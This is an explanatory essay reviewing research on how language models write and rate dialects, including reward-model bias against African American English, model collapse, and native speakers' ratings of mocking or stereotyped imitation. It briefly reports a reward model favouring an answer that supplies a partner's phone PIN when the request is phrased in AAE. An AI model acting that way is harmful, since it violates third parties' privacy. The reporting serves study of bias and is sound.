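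The BBC's Pidgin is genuine, unlike the Scots articles, and educated Nigerians tend to favour it. But one broadcaster's house style can come to represent the speech of some 120 million people. When Kou and colleagues tested chatbots, the ones that replied partly in Pidgin may have sounded like newsreaders. That wouldn't be insulting, but it would leave out much of how Nigerians talk.

### What preference training adds

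For the later training on pairs of answers, many developers use a reward model, a program that has learned from people's choices how to score answers. If it scores answers in one dialect higher than equivalent answers in another, training will pass that preference on to the chatbot.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They then converted the requests and answers into AAE using rules of its grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models preferred the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For example, one model favoured a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that supplied the number when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

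All 17 reward models scored an answer in standard English higher than the same answer in AAE, even when the request was in AAE. A chatbot trained on their scores would therefore learn to answer AAE in standard English.

The result was different for AAE that people had written. Mire and colleagues also tested the reward models on 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, each paired with a standard English version by a human translator. Nine of the models preferred the AAE, six preferred the standard English, and two had no clear preference. Mire and colleagues think this difference is partly because the texts came without a request, unlike the answers that reward models usually score. But the rules may also have produced awkward AAE, since AAE-speaking linguistics students had given the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that gives awkward AAE a lower score isn't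 necessarily biased against AAE that people write.

The source of the preference for standard English is also uncertain. Mire and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the reward models saw too little AAE in training. They based this suggestion on the same classifier that mistook lists of artists' names for AAE. Some of the people who chose between answers may also have thought of AAE as rude or incorrect, but developers publish little about who those people are.

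Mire and colleagues scored existing reward models but didn't train a chatbot with them, so the effect on a finished chatbot is an inference. Preference training also can't be the only cause, because Kou and colleagues found that AAE had almost vanished from OLMo-2-7B's replies before the model was trained on preference pairs. A push towards standard English explains why a chatbot writes too little AAE by default, but not why it exaggerates the dialect when someone asks for it. The songs, advertisements and spam in the original training text seem a likelier cause of the exaggeration.

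### When model-written dialect becomes training text

Much of what models write ends up on the web, where developers collect text to train the next models. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) argues that this could erode a dialect, even when people use models to help document it. One danger is prestige drift, in which standard forms gradually replace dialect ones. For example, a model writing Tunisian Arabic may replace the future marker "besh" with the standard "sawfa". Any one replacement is easy to miss, but they add up over many rounds of editing.

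Another danger comes from a problem called model collapse. In earlier experiments, models that trained on the output of other models lost the rare parts of what the originals had learned. A simple calculation shows why. If a word appears in a share $p$ of sentences, the chance that $n$ new sentences don't contain it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

when each sentence is independent of the others. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences in a dialect, and those sentences are all that the next model has to learn from. A word that belongs in one sentence in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and then the next model never sees it. A word that belongs in one sentence in 20, as "ain't" might, is practically certain to appear.

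If repeated over several generations, this would keep the features that everybody recognises and lose the rarer ones, which are often what a speech community would miss most. Combined with prestige drift, it could produce standard English with a few familiar markers added, which is close to a caricature even if no outsider wrote any of it.

Zaghouani says the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. There is better evidence for the first half of the loop, in which machine-written text reaches the places where developers look for training data. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit that pays people to translate articles and uses language models for most of the work. Wikipedia editors responded to the resulting errors with new restrictions. The problem can be much worse in smaller languages. Volunteers on four African-language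 editions have estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles are uncorrected machine translations.

The second half, in which the next model's dialect gets worse, remains a prediction. The experiments on model collapse weren't about dialects, and the calculation above leaves out human writers. As long as speakers keep writing online and developers keep collecting what they write, the next model can still learn a word that the previous one lost. The protection this gives depends on the proportion of human to machine text, and most web pages don't indicate which kind they contain. Zaghouani therefore wants anyone who adds model-written text to a dialect collection to label it and store it separately.

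## How native speakers rate dialect written by models

Counting features can show that a model's dialect differs from real speech, but not whether speakers mind the difference, so several groups of researchers have asked speakers directly. The answers seem to conflict. Speakers of ten varieties of English found more stereotyping in ChatGPT's replies when the model tried to match their writing, but Black Americans who read African American English written by three other models found it, on average, neither mocking nor offensive.

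### Translating into AAE in 2023

Deas and colleagues, whose study produced the poor ChatGPT rewrite about Red, collected 346 pieces of AAE from tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and hip hop lyrics. AAE speakers translated each one into standard English. Four models then translated in both directions: GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Flan-T5, which the researchers had trained on 72 of the pairs. AAE speakers who had worked on the translations rated a random sample of the results on five-point scales for how human a text seemed, how well it matched the intended variety, and how much of the original meaning and tone it kept.

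For every model except Flan-T5, the raters found the AAE less human and less like the intended variety than the standard English. Flan-T5 may be an exception because it changed so little. In one published example, its "AAE" was the same human-written standard English sentence it had been given.

The scores for meaning and tone showed the opposite pattern, with more lost when models translated AAE into standard English than the reverse. That makes sense, because a model can't translate an AAE sentence correctly if it misreads it. GPT-4 turned "It used to be broken controllers" into "It used to be that controllers would break", when the speaker meant that there used to be broken controllers. These scores therefore mainly reflect how well models understand AAE. The scores for human-likeness and dialect, which were poor, are better evidence of how well models imitate it. But the raters weren't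 asked about mockery or offence, so we know only that they found the AAE unconvincing.

### ChatGPT's ordinary replies

Fleisig and colleagues covered more varieties and asked more directly about harm. They took about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, and eight less prestigious ones that they call minoritized. They had GPT-3.5 reply to the messages without telling it to imitate them. Two members of the team then looked for ten typical features of each variety in the messages and the replies.

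| Variety | Share kept | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

*Dialect features in messages and in GPT-3.5's replies, averaged over two reviewers, from Fleisig and colleagues.*

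The gap between the standard varieties and the rest is large, but the choice of features slightly exaggerates it. The list for Standard American English includes the "-s" in "that helps", which almost any standard text will contain, so a reply can keep that feature without adapting to the user's dialect. Standard British English did well for the same reason, since nearly all the features it kept are also correct in American English. Where the two varieties differ, the model tended to use the American form. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies.

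Native speakers then rated 879 replies. Each person read 12 replies to messages in their own variety. Six came from GPT-3.5 answering normally, three from GPT-3.5 instructed to match the writer's style, and three from GPT-4 with the same instruction. The speakers scored the replies on nine five-point scales: stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension, formality, comprehension, naturalness, warmth, friendliness and respect.

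In the study, speakers of the minoritized varieties rated the model's normal replies as 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning than speakers of the standard varieties did. They also found the replies 15% more condescending and 8% less natural, and thought the model had understood the message less well. But they found them about 10% more respectful, possibly because a reply in standard English sounds polite.

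These percentages compare average ratings, not the share of replies that contained a stereotype. An increase from 2.0 to about 2.4 on the five-point scale would be 19%. Each group also rated replies to different kinds of message. The Americans rated answers to Reddit posts, for example, while the Jamaicans rated answers to personal letters. Some of the gap could come from the messages, or from how strictly each group used the scale.

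A bigger problem is that these replies contained hardly any dialect. They may well have been stereotyping, because a model can write perfect standard English and still make condescending assumptions about a Nigerian. But the 19% and 25% are weak evidence about inaccurate imitation, even though people could easily cite them as if they measured it. AAE was also an exception, because its speakers did not rate the normal replies as more stereotyping than the standard group did, and their ratings for demeaning content were among the lowest of the minoritized varieties.

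### What happened when ChatGPT imitated the writer

Native speakers rated GPT-3.5's replies to minoritized varieties as 10% more stereotyping when the model was instructed to match the writer's style than when it was not. Their ratings of how well it had understood the message fell by 6%. Ratings of how demeaning, condescending or natural the replies seemed did not change significantly. The instruction covered tone and formality as well as dialect, and the replies became much less formal, so some readers may have been reacting to the informality rather than to the imitated dialect.

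Fleisig and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 imitated dialects better than GPT-3.5, but that the better imitation brought more stereotyping. When both models had the same instruction to imitate a dialect, speakers of minoritized varieties found GPT-4 warmer and friendlier and rated its comprehension 10% higher, but they also rated it 14% higher for stereotyping.

However, the increase for Standard American and Standard British English was 39%. Ratings for demeaning content rose by 25% for these two varieties and by 1% for the others. To estimate roughly how much these differences matter, suppose we set the stereotyping score for GPT-3.5's normal replies to the standard varieties at 100 and then apply the reported changes in turn.

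| Replies | Standard varieties | Minoritized varieties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, normal | 100 | 119 |
| GPT-3.5, imitating | 110 | 131 |
| GPT-4, imitating | 153 | 149 |

*Stereotyping scores calculated from the percentages in Fleisig and colleagues, assuming that imitation raised GPT-3.5's score by 10% for both groups. The paper reports only that the changes were similar.*

The gap is gone by the last row, but the paper points out that this is because the replies to Americans and Britons got worse, while the replies to everyone else did not improve.

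The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 exaggerated whatever style it was copying. A Londoner who writes a casual message and gets a reply full of "mate" and "cheers" might reasonably call that a stereotype. If so, the rating measures clumsy imitation in general, and we can't take a high score as a sign of contempt for a low-status dialect. The ratings for GPT-4 also don't support one argument for harm, that imitation treats minoritized dialects worse than standard ones.

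The ratings still support a simpler complaint, that models give Jamaicans stereotyped replies. It doesn't help Jamaicans that Londoners get such replies too. The same rating may also matter more for Jamaicans, because Britons seldom lose a job or a flat for sounding like Standard English speakers.

I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure of 39%, though. The standard group includes only two varieties, and only a quarter of the survey dealt with GPT-4. If the 879 replies were divided in the same way, the figure is based on about 44 of them, and at most two people rated each one.

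The raters' comments were more mixed than the averages suggest. A Nigerian rater was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", and a Jamaican rater was impressed by how much patois the model understood. An AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE, an objection that more accurate imitation wouldn't resolve. Because the survey service operated mainly in richer countries, many of the raters for varieties such as Nigerian and Singaporean English lived abroad and may not have known how people in their home countries write now.

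### AAE written from real examples

Sandoval and colleagues got much more favourable results. They recruited 228 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE and collected 8,654 judgments of 1,357 texts. Each text began with a few real words from an interview with an AAE speaker, an AAE tweet, or a radio interview in standard English. The rest was either the person's own words or a continuation by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral, and the raters didn't know which. For the AAE texts, the researchers instructed the model to continue in AAE and included two to five other real examples in the prompt.

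The raters said how much they agreed with six statements, and the researchers scored their answers from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table leaves out the statements on whether the text was coherent and whether it sounded like a White American.

| Statement | Kind of text | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains AAE features | AAE interviews | 0.18 | 1.18* | 0.86* | 0.72 |
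| | AAE tweets | -0.57 | 0.99* | 0.57* | 0.66* |
| A Black American would say it | AAE interviews | 0.39 | 1.01* | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | AAE tweets | -0.30 | 0.79* | 0.22 | 0.37* |
| It sounds like mockery | AAE interviews | -0.88 | -0.57 | -0.46 | -0.74 |
| | AAE tweets | -0.79 | -0.57 | 0.14* | -0.20 |
| | Standard interviews | -1.47 | -1.61 | -1.63 | -1.60 |
| It would offend me from a chatbot | AAE interviews | -0.78 | -0.86 | -0.53 | -0.86 |
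| | AAE tweets | -0.96 | -0.57 | -0.07* | -0.55 |
| | Standard interviews | -1.48 | -1.60 | -1.56 | -1.60 |

*Average agreement, from Sandoval and colleagues. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the text by people.*

On average, the raters disagreed that the models' AAE was mocking or offensive, except in Llama's tweets. They leaned very slightly towards calling those tweets mocking and were about neutral on whether they were offensive. Both ratings differed significantly from those for real tweets. Llama 3 also overused "ain't" in the tweets that Dunlap and McCoy studied. This is consistent with the ratings, but it is only weak evidence because the prompts were different.

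The results are favourable to the models, but they don't quite show that people and models write dialect equally well. In all six comparisons of AAE, native speakers rated the models' text closer to mockery than the human text. Only one of these differences was significant under the strict test used, but their consistent direction suggests a real difference. In the interviews, the ratings for offence showed no such pattern, and two of the models did slightly better than people.

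Averages can also hide a sizeable minority of unhappy raters. For example, GPT-4o mini scored -0.57 for mockery. The ratings of 100 people would have exactly that average if 25 agreed that a text sounds like mockery, 18 were neutral, 32 disagreed and 25 strongly disagreed. Sandoval and colleagues make the same general point, and print some of the texts that raters disliked most.

### More AAE than people use?

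GPT-4o mini's interviews scored 1.18 for features of African American English (AAE), while the real interviews scored 0.18. The higher score could mean that the model wrote AAE successfully or that it overused its features. Sandoval and colleagues allow for both, noting that some speakers may find it excessive when a model uses more AAE than the human text does.

The scores measure how firmly people agreed that a text contained AAE features, not how many it contained, so a text with three obvious features could easily score higher than one with six subtle ones. The human text is also an odd baseline, because it came from people talking in interviews, some of whom used little AAE, while the models had instructions to write in it. Transcribers' notes about things like laughter may also have lowered its ratings. The real tweets are barely usable as a baseline, because raters tended to disagree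 that they contained any AAE features, even though they came from an AAE collection.

There is even some evidence that GPT-4o mini used too little AAE grammar. In the interviews it invented for Dunlap and McCoy's study, it used several AAE features far less often than real speakers did, though the prompt was different and didn't include the same real examples. But raters may have been responding largely to vocabulary and to spellings like "tryna", which are easier to notice than grammar.

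Raters found the extra AAE more believable, scoring it 1.01 against 0.39 on the statement that a Black American would say it. The mockery score rose slightly, but not significantly. We'd expect a caricature to seem less believable or more mocking, so I think this counts as a success with some exaggeration. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. A reader may agree that a stereotyped text sounds "like something a Black American would say" because it matches the stereotype.

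### Bavarian from the same model

GPT-4o mini did much worse in Bavarian. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, had it write 1,500 short questions and answers in the dialect, to use as training data for other models. A native speaker checked 100 of the pairs and found that 70% of the questions were in standard German, but only 6% of the answers were.

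In May and June 2025, 76 dialect speakers rated ten answers, nine by the model and one by a human translator. They judged how much dialect each answer contained and its authenticity, meaning whether they would say such a sentence themselves. On scales from 0 to 3, the model's answers averaged 1.1 for dialect and 1.4 for authenticity, compared with 2.5 and 1.8 for the human translation.

Some of the mistakes were glaring. Asked whether the beer was cold, the model answered "Es steht's im Kühlschrank", presumably for "It's in the fridge", but a Bavarian would read it as "You're all in the fridge". Another answer used "sabbeln" (to blabber), a word from northern Germany. Yet most of the speakers said they would use "I hab's vergessen" ("I forgot"), which has only one dialect word.

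The human translation scored a modest 1.8 for authenticity, but that doesn't mean the translator got Bavarian wrong. She came from Upper Bavaria, and speakers from there rated the sentence higher than speakers from Lower Bavaria did. Speakers asked "would you say this?" can answer no to good dialect from a neighbouring area. They can also answer yes to something close to standard German, since they speak that as well.

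The averages also don't measure how good GPT-4o mini's Bavarian usually is, because Winkler and colleagues picked the nine answers to show different kinds of error and levels of quality. A single human sentence is also a weak basis for comparison. Still, the survey shows that speakers notice these errors.

The study did not assess whether the answers were stereotyped, but the larger collection suggests that some were. In the Bavarian pairs, the model repeatedly mentioned beer, pretzels, meat loaf and traditional inns. The words for these never appeared in the 1,500 pairs that the same model wrote in standard German.

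### Why the results differ

The studies differed in almost everything that could affect a rating.

| Study | Models | What the model had to go on | Human dialect rated too? | Questions about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deas and colleagues | GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Flan-T5 | A standard text to translate | Yes | None |
| Fleisig and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | One message from a speaker | No | Stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension |
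| Sandoval and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3, Mixtral | The start of a real text and two to five real examples | Yes | Mockery, offence |
| Winkler and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Instructions and six sample pairs | One sentence | None |

*Main differences between the rating studies.*

The most important difference between the studies is what the researchers compared the models with. Sandoval and colleagues compared the models' AAE with AAE written by people and found little difference in mockery or offence. Fleisig and colleagues had no human replies, so they compared minoritized varieties with standard ones, or one model with another. The models in the study by Sandoval and colleagues look much worse when compared with standard English, because raters found all three models' AAE significantly more mocking and more offensive than the same models' standard English.

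But people's own AAE was also rated worse than standard English on this comparison. For mockery, GPT-4o mini's AAE interviews scored 1.04 points higher than its standard English ones. Real AAE interviews scored 0.59 points higher than real standard English ones, although nobody in them was making fun of anyone. The gap between the real interviews was therefore more than half as large as the model's. Perhaps seeing AAE written down in a survey that asks about mockery makes some readers suspicious.

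Singaporean raters in the study by Fleisig and colleagues did find more stereotyping when GPT-3.5 began to imitate Singlish, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from poor imitation. Some of it might have appeared with any reply that contained Singlish, however good. The raters didn't read replies by real Singaporeans, and they might have called some of those stereotyped too.

The prompts probably mattered as well. The models that Sandoval and colleagues tried struggled without real examples, so the favourable ratings apply to AAE written with examples in the prompt, which an ordinary user who types "answer in AAE" doesn't supply. Examples could also help to explain why GPT-4o mini did well in AAE and badly in Bavarian, where the sample pairs were meant to illustrate types of answer. But its training text presumably contains much less Bavarian than AAE, and nobody has tested the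 effects of examples and training text separately.

AAE is also the only dialect in both studies with questions about harm. It was among the better-rated minoritized varieties for GPT-3.5's normal replies, so a study of AAE alone could easily produce more favorable ratings than one that includes Indian or Jamaican English. Sandoval and colleagues also used newer models than GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, which may explain part of the improvement.

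Finally, ratings can depend on how the question is worded. Painter and colleagues asked two people per variety which of two texts was more dialectal. Excluding ties, they chose the text from a dialect-trained model over the ordinary one 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for British. Raters could also choose a caricature as the more dialectal text. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, raters looked specifically for exaggeration, which the 228 Black Americans were not asked to do, and flagged about a third of the models' ordinary continuations.

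A chatbot's reply can also seem wrong to native speakers when it uses features that real speakers use. In *DialectLLM*, native speakers objected to informal or exaggerated features in some model replies, such as "youse" and the filler "like". Linguists working on the project had already marked the same features as unsuitable for a model's replies.

### Arabic, Singlish and newer models

The most recent model that speakers rated in these studies is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested on Arabic dialects. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) had six models or model settings translate English conversations into the dialects of 13 countries. Native speakers scored whether each translation sounded like a native speaker's. A score of 5 meant fully authentic, 3 meant a mixture of dialect and standard Arabic, and 2 meant correct standard Arabic with no dialect.

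| Model | Jordan | Saudi Arabia | Morocco | Egypt | Tunisia | Mauritania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.87 | 4.63 | 4.35 | 3.56 | 3.24 | 3.01 |
| Command A | 3.95 | 4.36 | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.85 | 2.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.41 | 4.15 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.15 | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.02 | 2.22 | 2.04 |

*Ratings for dialect and fluency in six of the 13 countries, from El Mekki and colleagues. The Gemini scores are for its setting with more reasoning.*

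Across all 13 countries, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 4.2 and Aya Expanse 2.9. Ratings clearly depended on the model, but also on the dialect, since even Gemini's Mauritanian was rated only about halfway to sounding native. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because Jordan, Egypt and Tunisia had only one rater each. Egypt's surprisingly low score, for example, may just reflect a strict rater.

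Training on a dialect can help a smaller model. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), Saudi speakers gave a model trained on their dialects 69% for dialect correctness, compared with 28% for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B.

The Arabic studies mostly treat slipping into Standard Arabic as the main danger. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) had eight annotators score 7,200 outputs for authenticity, fluency, coherence and formality. None of these projects asked speakers whether they felt mocked or stereotyped. A model that scores 4.8 for sounding Jordanian might still put clichés about Jordanians into its own writing, and a translation test wouldn't reveal this because the content comes from the English original.

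*Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (2023) describes ChatGPT's Singlish as fluent, but native speakers noticed odd word choices. In one sentence, the model compared family ties to "sotong and chilli sauce" (squid with chilli sauce), which puzzled the speakers.

None of these ratings covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The Arabic results suggest that newer models may sound more natural, but they don't show whether Singaporeans or AAE speakers would now find the imitations less stereotyped.

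Researchers increasingly save time by having one model grade another, which is a poor substitute for asking native speakers. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to grade translations into 13 Arabic dialects. It gave its own translations 4.53 out of 5 and those by native speakers 3.86. The native speakers' translations may have been a little stiff, as translations often are. But when GPT-5 continued conversations in a requested dialect, it gave its own replies 0.96 out of 1, while a separate language identification program matched only 45% of them to the right country's dialect. That program makes mistakes too, especially between neighbouring dialects, so native speakers of each dialect would need to read the replies to settle the matter.

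## How speakers respond to a chatbot that uses their dialect

A chatbot user, unlike someone rating a sentence in a survey, has to decide whether to believe an answer and act on it, and the dialect of the answer may affect that decision. In the largest experiment on this question, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), most AAE speakers preferred an agent that wrote standard English to one that wrote AAE.

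### Taking suggestions in AAE or standard English

Basoah and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who said they often used AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who often used Queer slang, which draws heavily on AAE and includes expressions such as "throwing shade" (subtly insulting someone). Each person watched two videos of less than a minute, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. They answered ten questions about each video, on details that few viewers notice, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One agent offered help in standard English for one video, and another agent offered help in the participant's own variety for the other.

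For each question, participants saw only the opening of the agent's suggestion, such as "Of course, I think it's..." or "Fa sho, I feel like it's...", and never the answer itself. They had to decide from this wording alone whether to use the agent's answer or work out their own. Participants were told they would gain points for accepting correct answers and lose points for accepting wrong ones, though nobody kept score.

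Both agents used phrases prepared in advance instead of generating replies live. GPT-4 translated a set of standard phrases into AAE, using real AAE as examples. Five checkers then judged which of several dialects each phrase sounded like, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose AAE. For the Queer slang, GPT-4 imitated celebrities such as RuPaul, and the phrases went through a similar check.

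The table gives the results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suggestions | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | -0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Lack of frustration | 0.22* | 0.25* |
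| Social presence (a sense of human contact) | -0.06 | -0.23* |
| Choice of agent, compared with an even split | 0.43* | 0.01 |

*Values of d from Basoah and colleagues. Positive values favour the standard agent and negative values the dialect agent. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.*

AAE speakers accepted 72.0% of the standard agent's suggestions and 68.4% of the AAE agent's, a difference of about one question in 28. Their preference was much stronger when they were asked directly, and 70% chose the standard agent. Queer slang speakers split almost evenly between the two agents. They found the queer slang agent more frustrating, but also felt more human warmth and sociability from it.

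The small gap in reliance may come from less confident wording rather than dialect. In the AAE versions, "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", and "I'm somewhat confident it's" became "I'm kinda sure it be". Someone with no opinion of AAE might trust "kinda certain" a little less. The Queer slang phrases changed only the greeting, as in "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's", which makes the two groups harder to compare. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because people often learn AAE at home as a first language and pick up Queer slang later. That is plausible, but the AAE agent's less confident wording may also have contributed.

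Lower reliance isn't necessarily a harm either. Accepting fewer suggestions would leave people worse off only if the suggestions were good, and here there were no right or wrong answers.

### Recognising AAE is not the same as accepting it

The figures for AAE speakers cover only the 399 who said that the AAE agent "definitely" sounded as if it was using AAE and that the standard agent did not at all. Most of them still preferred the standard agent, so people can recognise text as their dialect without welcoming it.

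The way the researchers chose the phrases may have contributed to this. Checkers judged only which dialect a phrase belonged to, and a caricature passes that test easily because it is hard to mistake for another dialect. The checkers came from the general public, so a subtle phrase that only an AAE speaker would recognise was unlikely to be chosen. Five of the ten chosen phrases begin with "Fa sho". Another, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be...", introduced the answer to a question about which player caught the most passes. Habitual "be" doesn't fit an answer about a single game, but at least four of the five people who checked the phrase called it AAE.

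Participants also explained in their own words why they preferred one agent, and the researchers tagged the comments by theme.

| Tag for comments on the dialect agent | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Resonates (familiar or relatable) | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Positive emotions | 4.2% | 32.0% |
| Seems more human | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Unnatural | 3.4% | – |
| Unserious | 2.6% | – |
| Exaggerated usage | – | 7.0% |
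| Disrespectful | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Negative emotions | 0.8% | 8.2% |

*Selected tags as a share of all participants in each group, from Basoah and colleagues. A dash means that the researchers had no such tag for that group.*

One AAE speaker wrote that the agent's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said its AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". A Queer slang speaker enjoyed "being called diva", but others objected that nobody uses slang that constantly.

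Basoah and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers preferred the standard agent mainly because the model couldn't use AAE naturally or respectfully. Their counts don't really support this. They tagged 17 comments as "unnatural" and seven as "disrespectful", but 78 praised the standard agent as easy to understand and 58 praised its formal tone. The counts probably understate the offence, because participants were asked which agent they preferred, not what was wrong with the other one. Even so, the number of people who take offence at an imitation is a poor guide to how many would rather not use it. Queer slang speakers called their agent disrespectful nearly four times as often as AAE speakers did, but as a group they didn't prefer the standard agent.

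### Text and voice

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied how much AAE a chatbot used. The researchers took 100 model-written conversations set in places such as shops, clinics and classrooms, and had three models (Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) rewrite the chatbot's side in light, medium or heavy AAE. For the heavy version, they told the models to write speech that people unfamiliar with AAE would find difficult to understand.

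Twelve university students rated the results on five-point scales, with the original standard English conversation alongside. All had grown up around AAE and still used it often. They read finished conversations instead of chatting with the models, so the study did not closely match ordinary use.

On average, the students rated the standard version best on every quality they compared, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Ratings generally fell as the AAE got heavier. The light and medium versions still mostly scored above the midpoint for warmth, trustworthiness and ease of communication, and the students found them about as inoffensive as standard English. The heavy version got the worst ratings for offence, but even those were on the inoffensive side of the scale. Finch and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their discussion that it was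 exaggerated and offensive.

The heavy version was heavy mainly because it respelled words to show pronunciation, more than three times per turn. Llama's maths tutor, for example, told a student, "Fust t'ing, take yo' time 'n' read da problem real good". The spelling "t'ing" suggests Caribbean English more than AAE. The prompts asked for a middle-aged woman, but the raters said most of the models sounded like a young man.

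The researchers then turned Claude's versions into speech, using a program that copied the voice of an African American woman from a recorded interview. Eight AAE speakers compared the results with a baseline of standard English in a Standard American voice. They rated the African American voice reading standard English highest. It scored higher than the baseline on ease of communication, similarity to the listener, fit with the role and willingness to engage, but slightly lower on clarity. Light AAE in the same voice also improved on the baseline for warmth, similarity and willingness to engage, while heavy AAE did worse on most measures.

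Finch and colleagues present this as a benefit of combining an African American voice with some AAE. But the voice did best without any AAE wording, so the results are better evidence for using the voice than for using the dialect. The study also used only one recorded speaker for each accent, so listeners may have liked one woman's voice rather than her accent.

A more recent experiment used a live voice, but most participants were from outside the community. Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, had 33 teachers solve problems in small groups with a chatbot that spoke in a British, Indian or African American accent. The underlying model received no information about the accent, so the accent should not have affected its wording. The teachers' ratings of the chatbot's competence, manners and personality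 did not differ significantly by accent, but in the group discussions the teachers tended to treat the British voice as a tool and the other two more like fellow group members.

Only one of the 33 teachers was African American. Because of a technical fault, two of the four groups assigned the African American voice received only text, so just six people heard the voice. The experiment provides slight evidence of how outsiders may treat a Black-sounding chatbot, and almost none of how AAE speakers would.

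### Why would an AAE speaker prefer standard English?

Poor imitation seems to explain only part of the resistance to chatbots that use AAE. It fits the low ratings for heavy AAE, and even the milder rewrites in the study by Finch and colleagues had problems that would have put some readers off in any dialect. In one, Claude replaced a tutor's neutral offer of help with "Baby, I know how that math can be rough sometimes". But some of the resistance seems to be to a chatbot using AAE at all, because in the ratings that Sandoval and colleagues collected, even real AAE did worse than real standard English when people imagined it coming from a chatbot.

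The setting may matter more than the quality of the imitation. People who want to know the colour of a watch may expect a plain answer, as they might from a librarian who speaks AAE at home. The 58 comments about formality and the wide gap in how well the chatbots suited their roles are consistent with this. Speakers of other varieties of English seem to have similar preferences. In *DialectLLM*, native speakers of six varieties, including Irish, Nigerian and Indian English, compared two replies that both used local words and spelling. On average, they preferred the reply with fewer features of dialect grammar in 80.65% of pairs and the reply with more in 4.23%.

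However, the wording of the task may have influenced that result. In an earlier comparison of the same kind, raters were instructed that a model generally should not use nonstandard constructions such as double negatives. If the raters here had the same instructions, they were partly following them. The preference also varied, from 99% of pairs for Irish English to 53% for Indian English.

The setting doesn't fully explain why some speakers dislike a chatbot's use of AAE, because some also criticized it in a task where AAE belongs. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 Black Americans, who spent three minutes writing gossip as if texting a best friend. The interviewer then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular. One participant gave ChatGPT an "A for effort" but said it didn't sound like her. Another was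 reminded of "old 70's movies" with Black characters and found it almost disrespectful for ChatGPT to carry on her story.

The continuation that the researchers print shows why someone might think of old films. It offers to "give you the 411" on the actor Jamie Foxx, and "411" was fashionable slang for "information" in the 1990s. It also contains good AAE, such as "like ain't nothing happened". So a clumsy imitation can bother speakers even in a casual setting. But thirteen people are too few to show how common this reaction is, and much of the harshest criticism came from the woman who mentioned the films. Other participants wanted chatbots to be able to use AAE.

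She also said that she couldn't identify with ChatGPT and that it was "making a lot of assumptions" about her, objections that would still hold if its AAE were flawless. In the experiment with the videos, one AAE speaker disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". This distrust is about who built the system and whether they have any claim to the dialect. It probably affected some people strongly, but few participants raised it, and nobody told them who had made either agent.

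Speakers can also distrust developers when software fails to recognise their dialect. One of the 13 complained that autocorrect would turn "fleek", a word of praise, into "flake", because "it wasn't built for us". She wanted the software to recognise her words, which it could do without using them itself. A model's ability to recognise AAE can be separate from its tendency to write it. Of the three model setups that De Timmerman and colleagues compared, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at detecting AAE features, but its continuations contained the fewest. An AAE speaker who prefers replies in standard English may still want a model that understands AAE.

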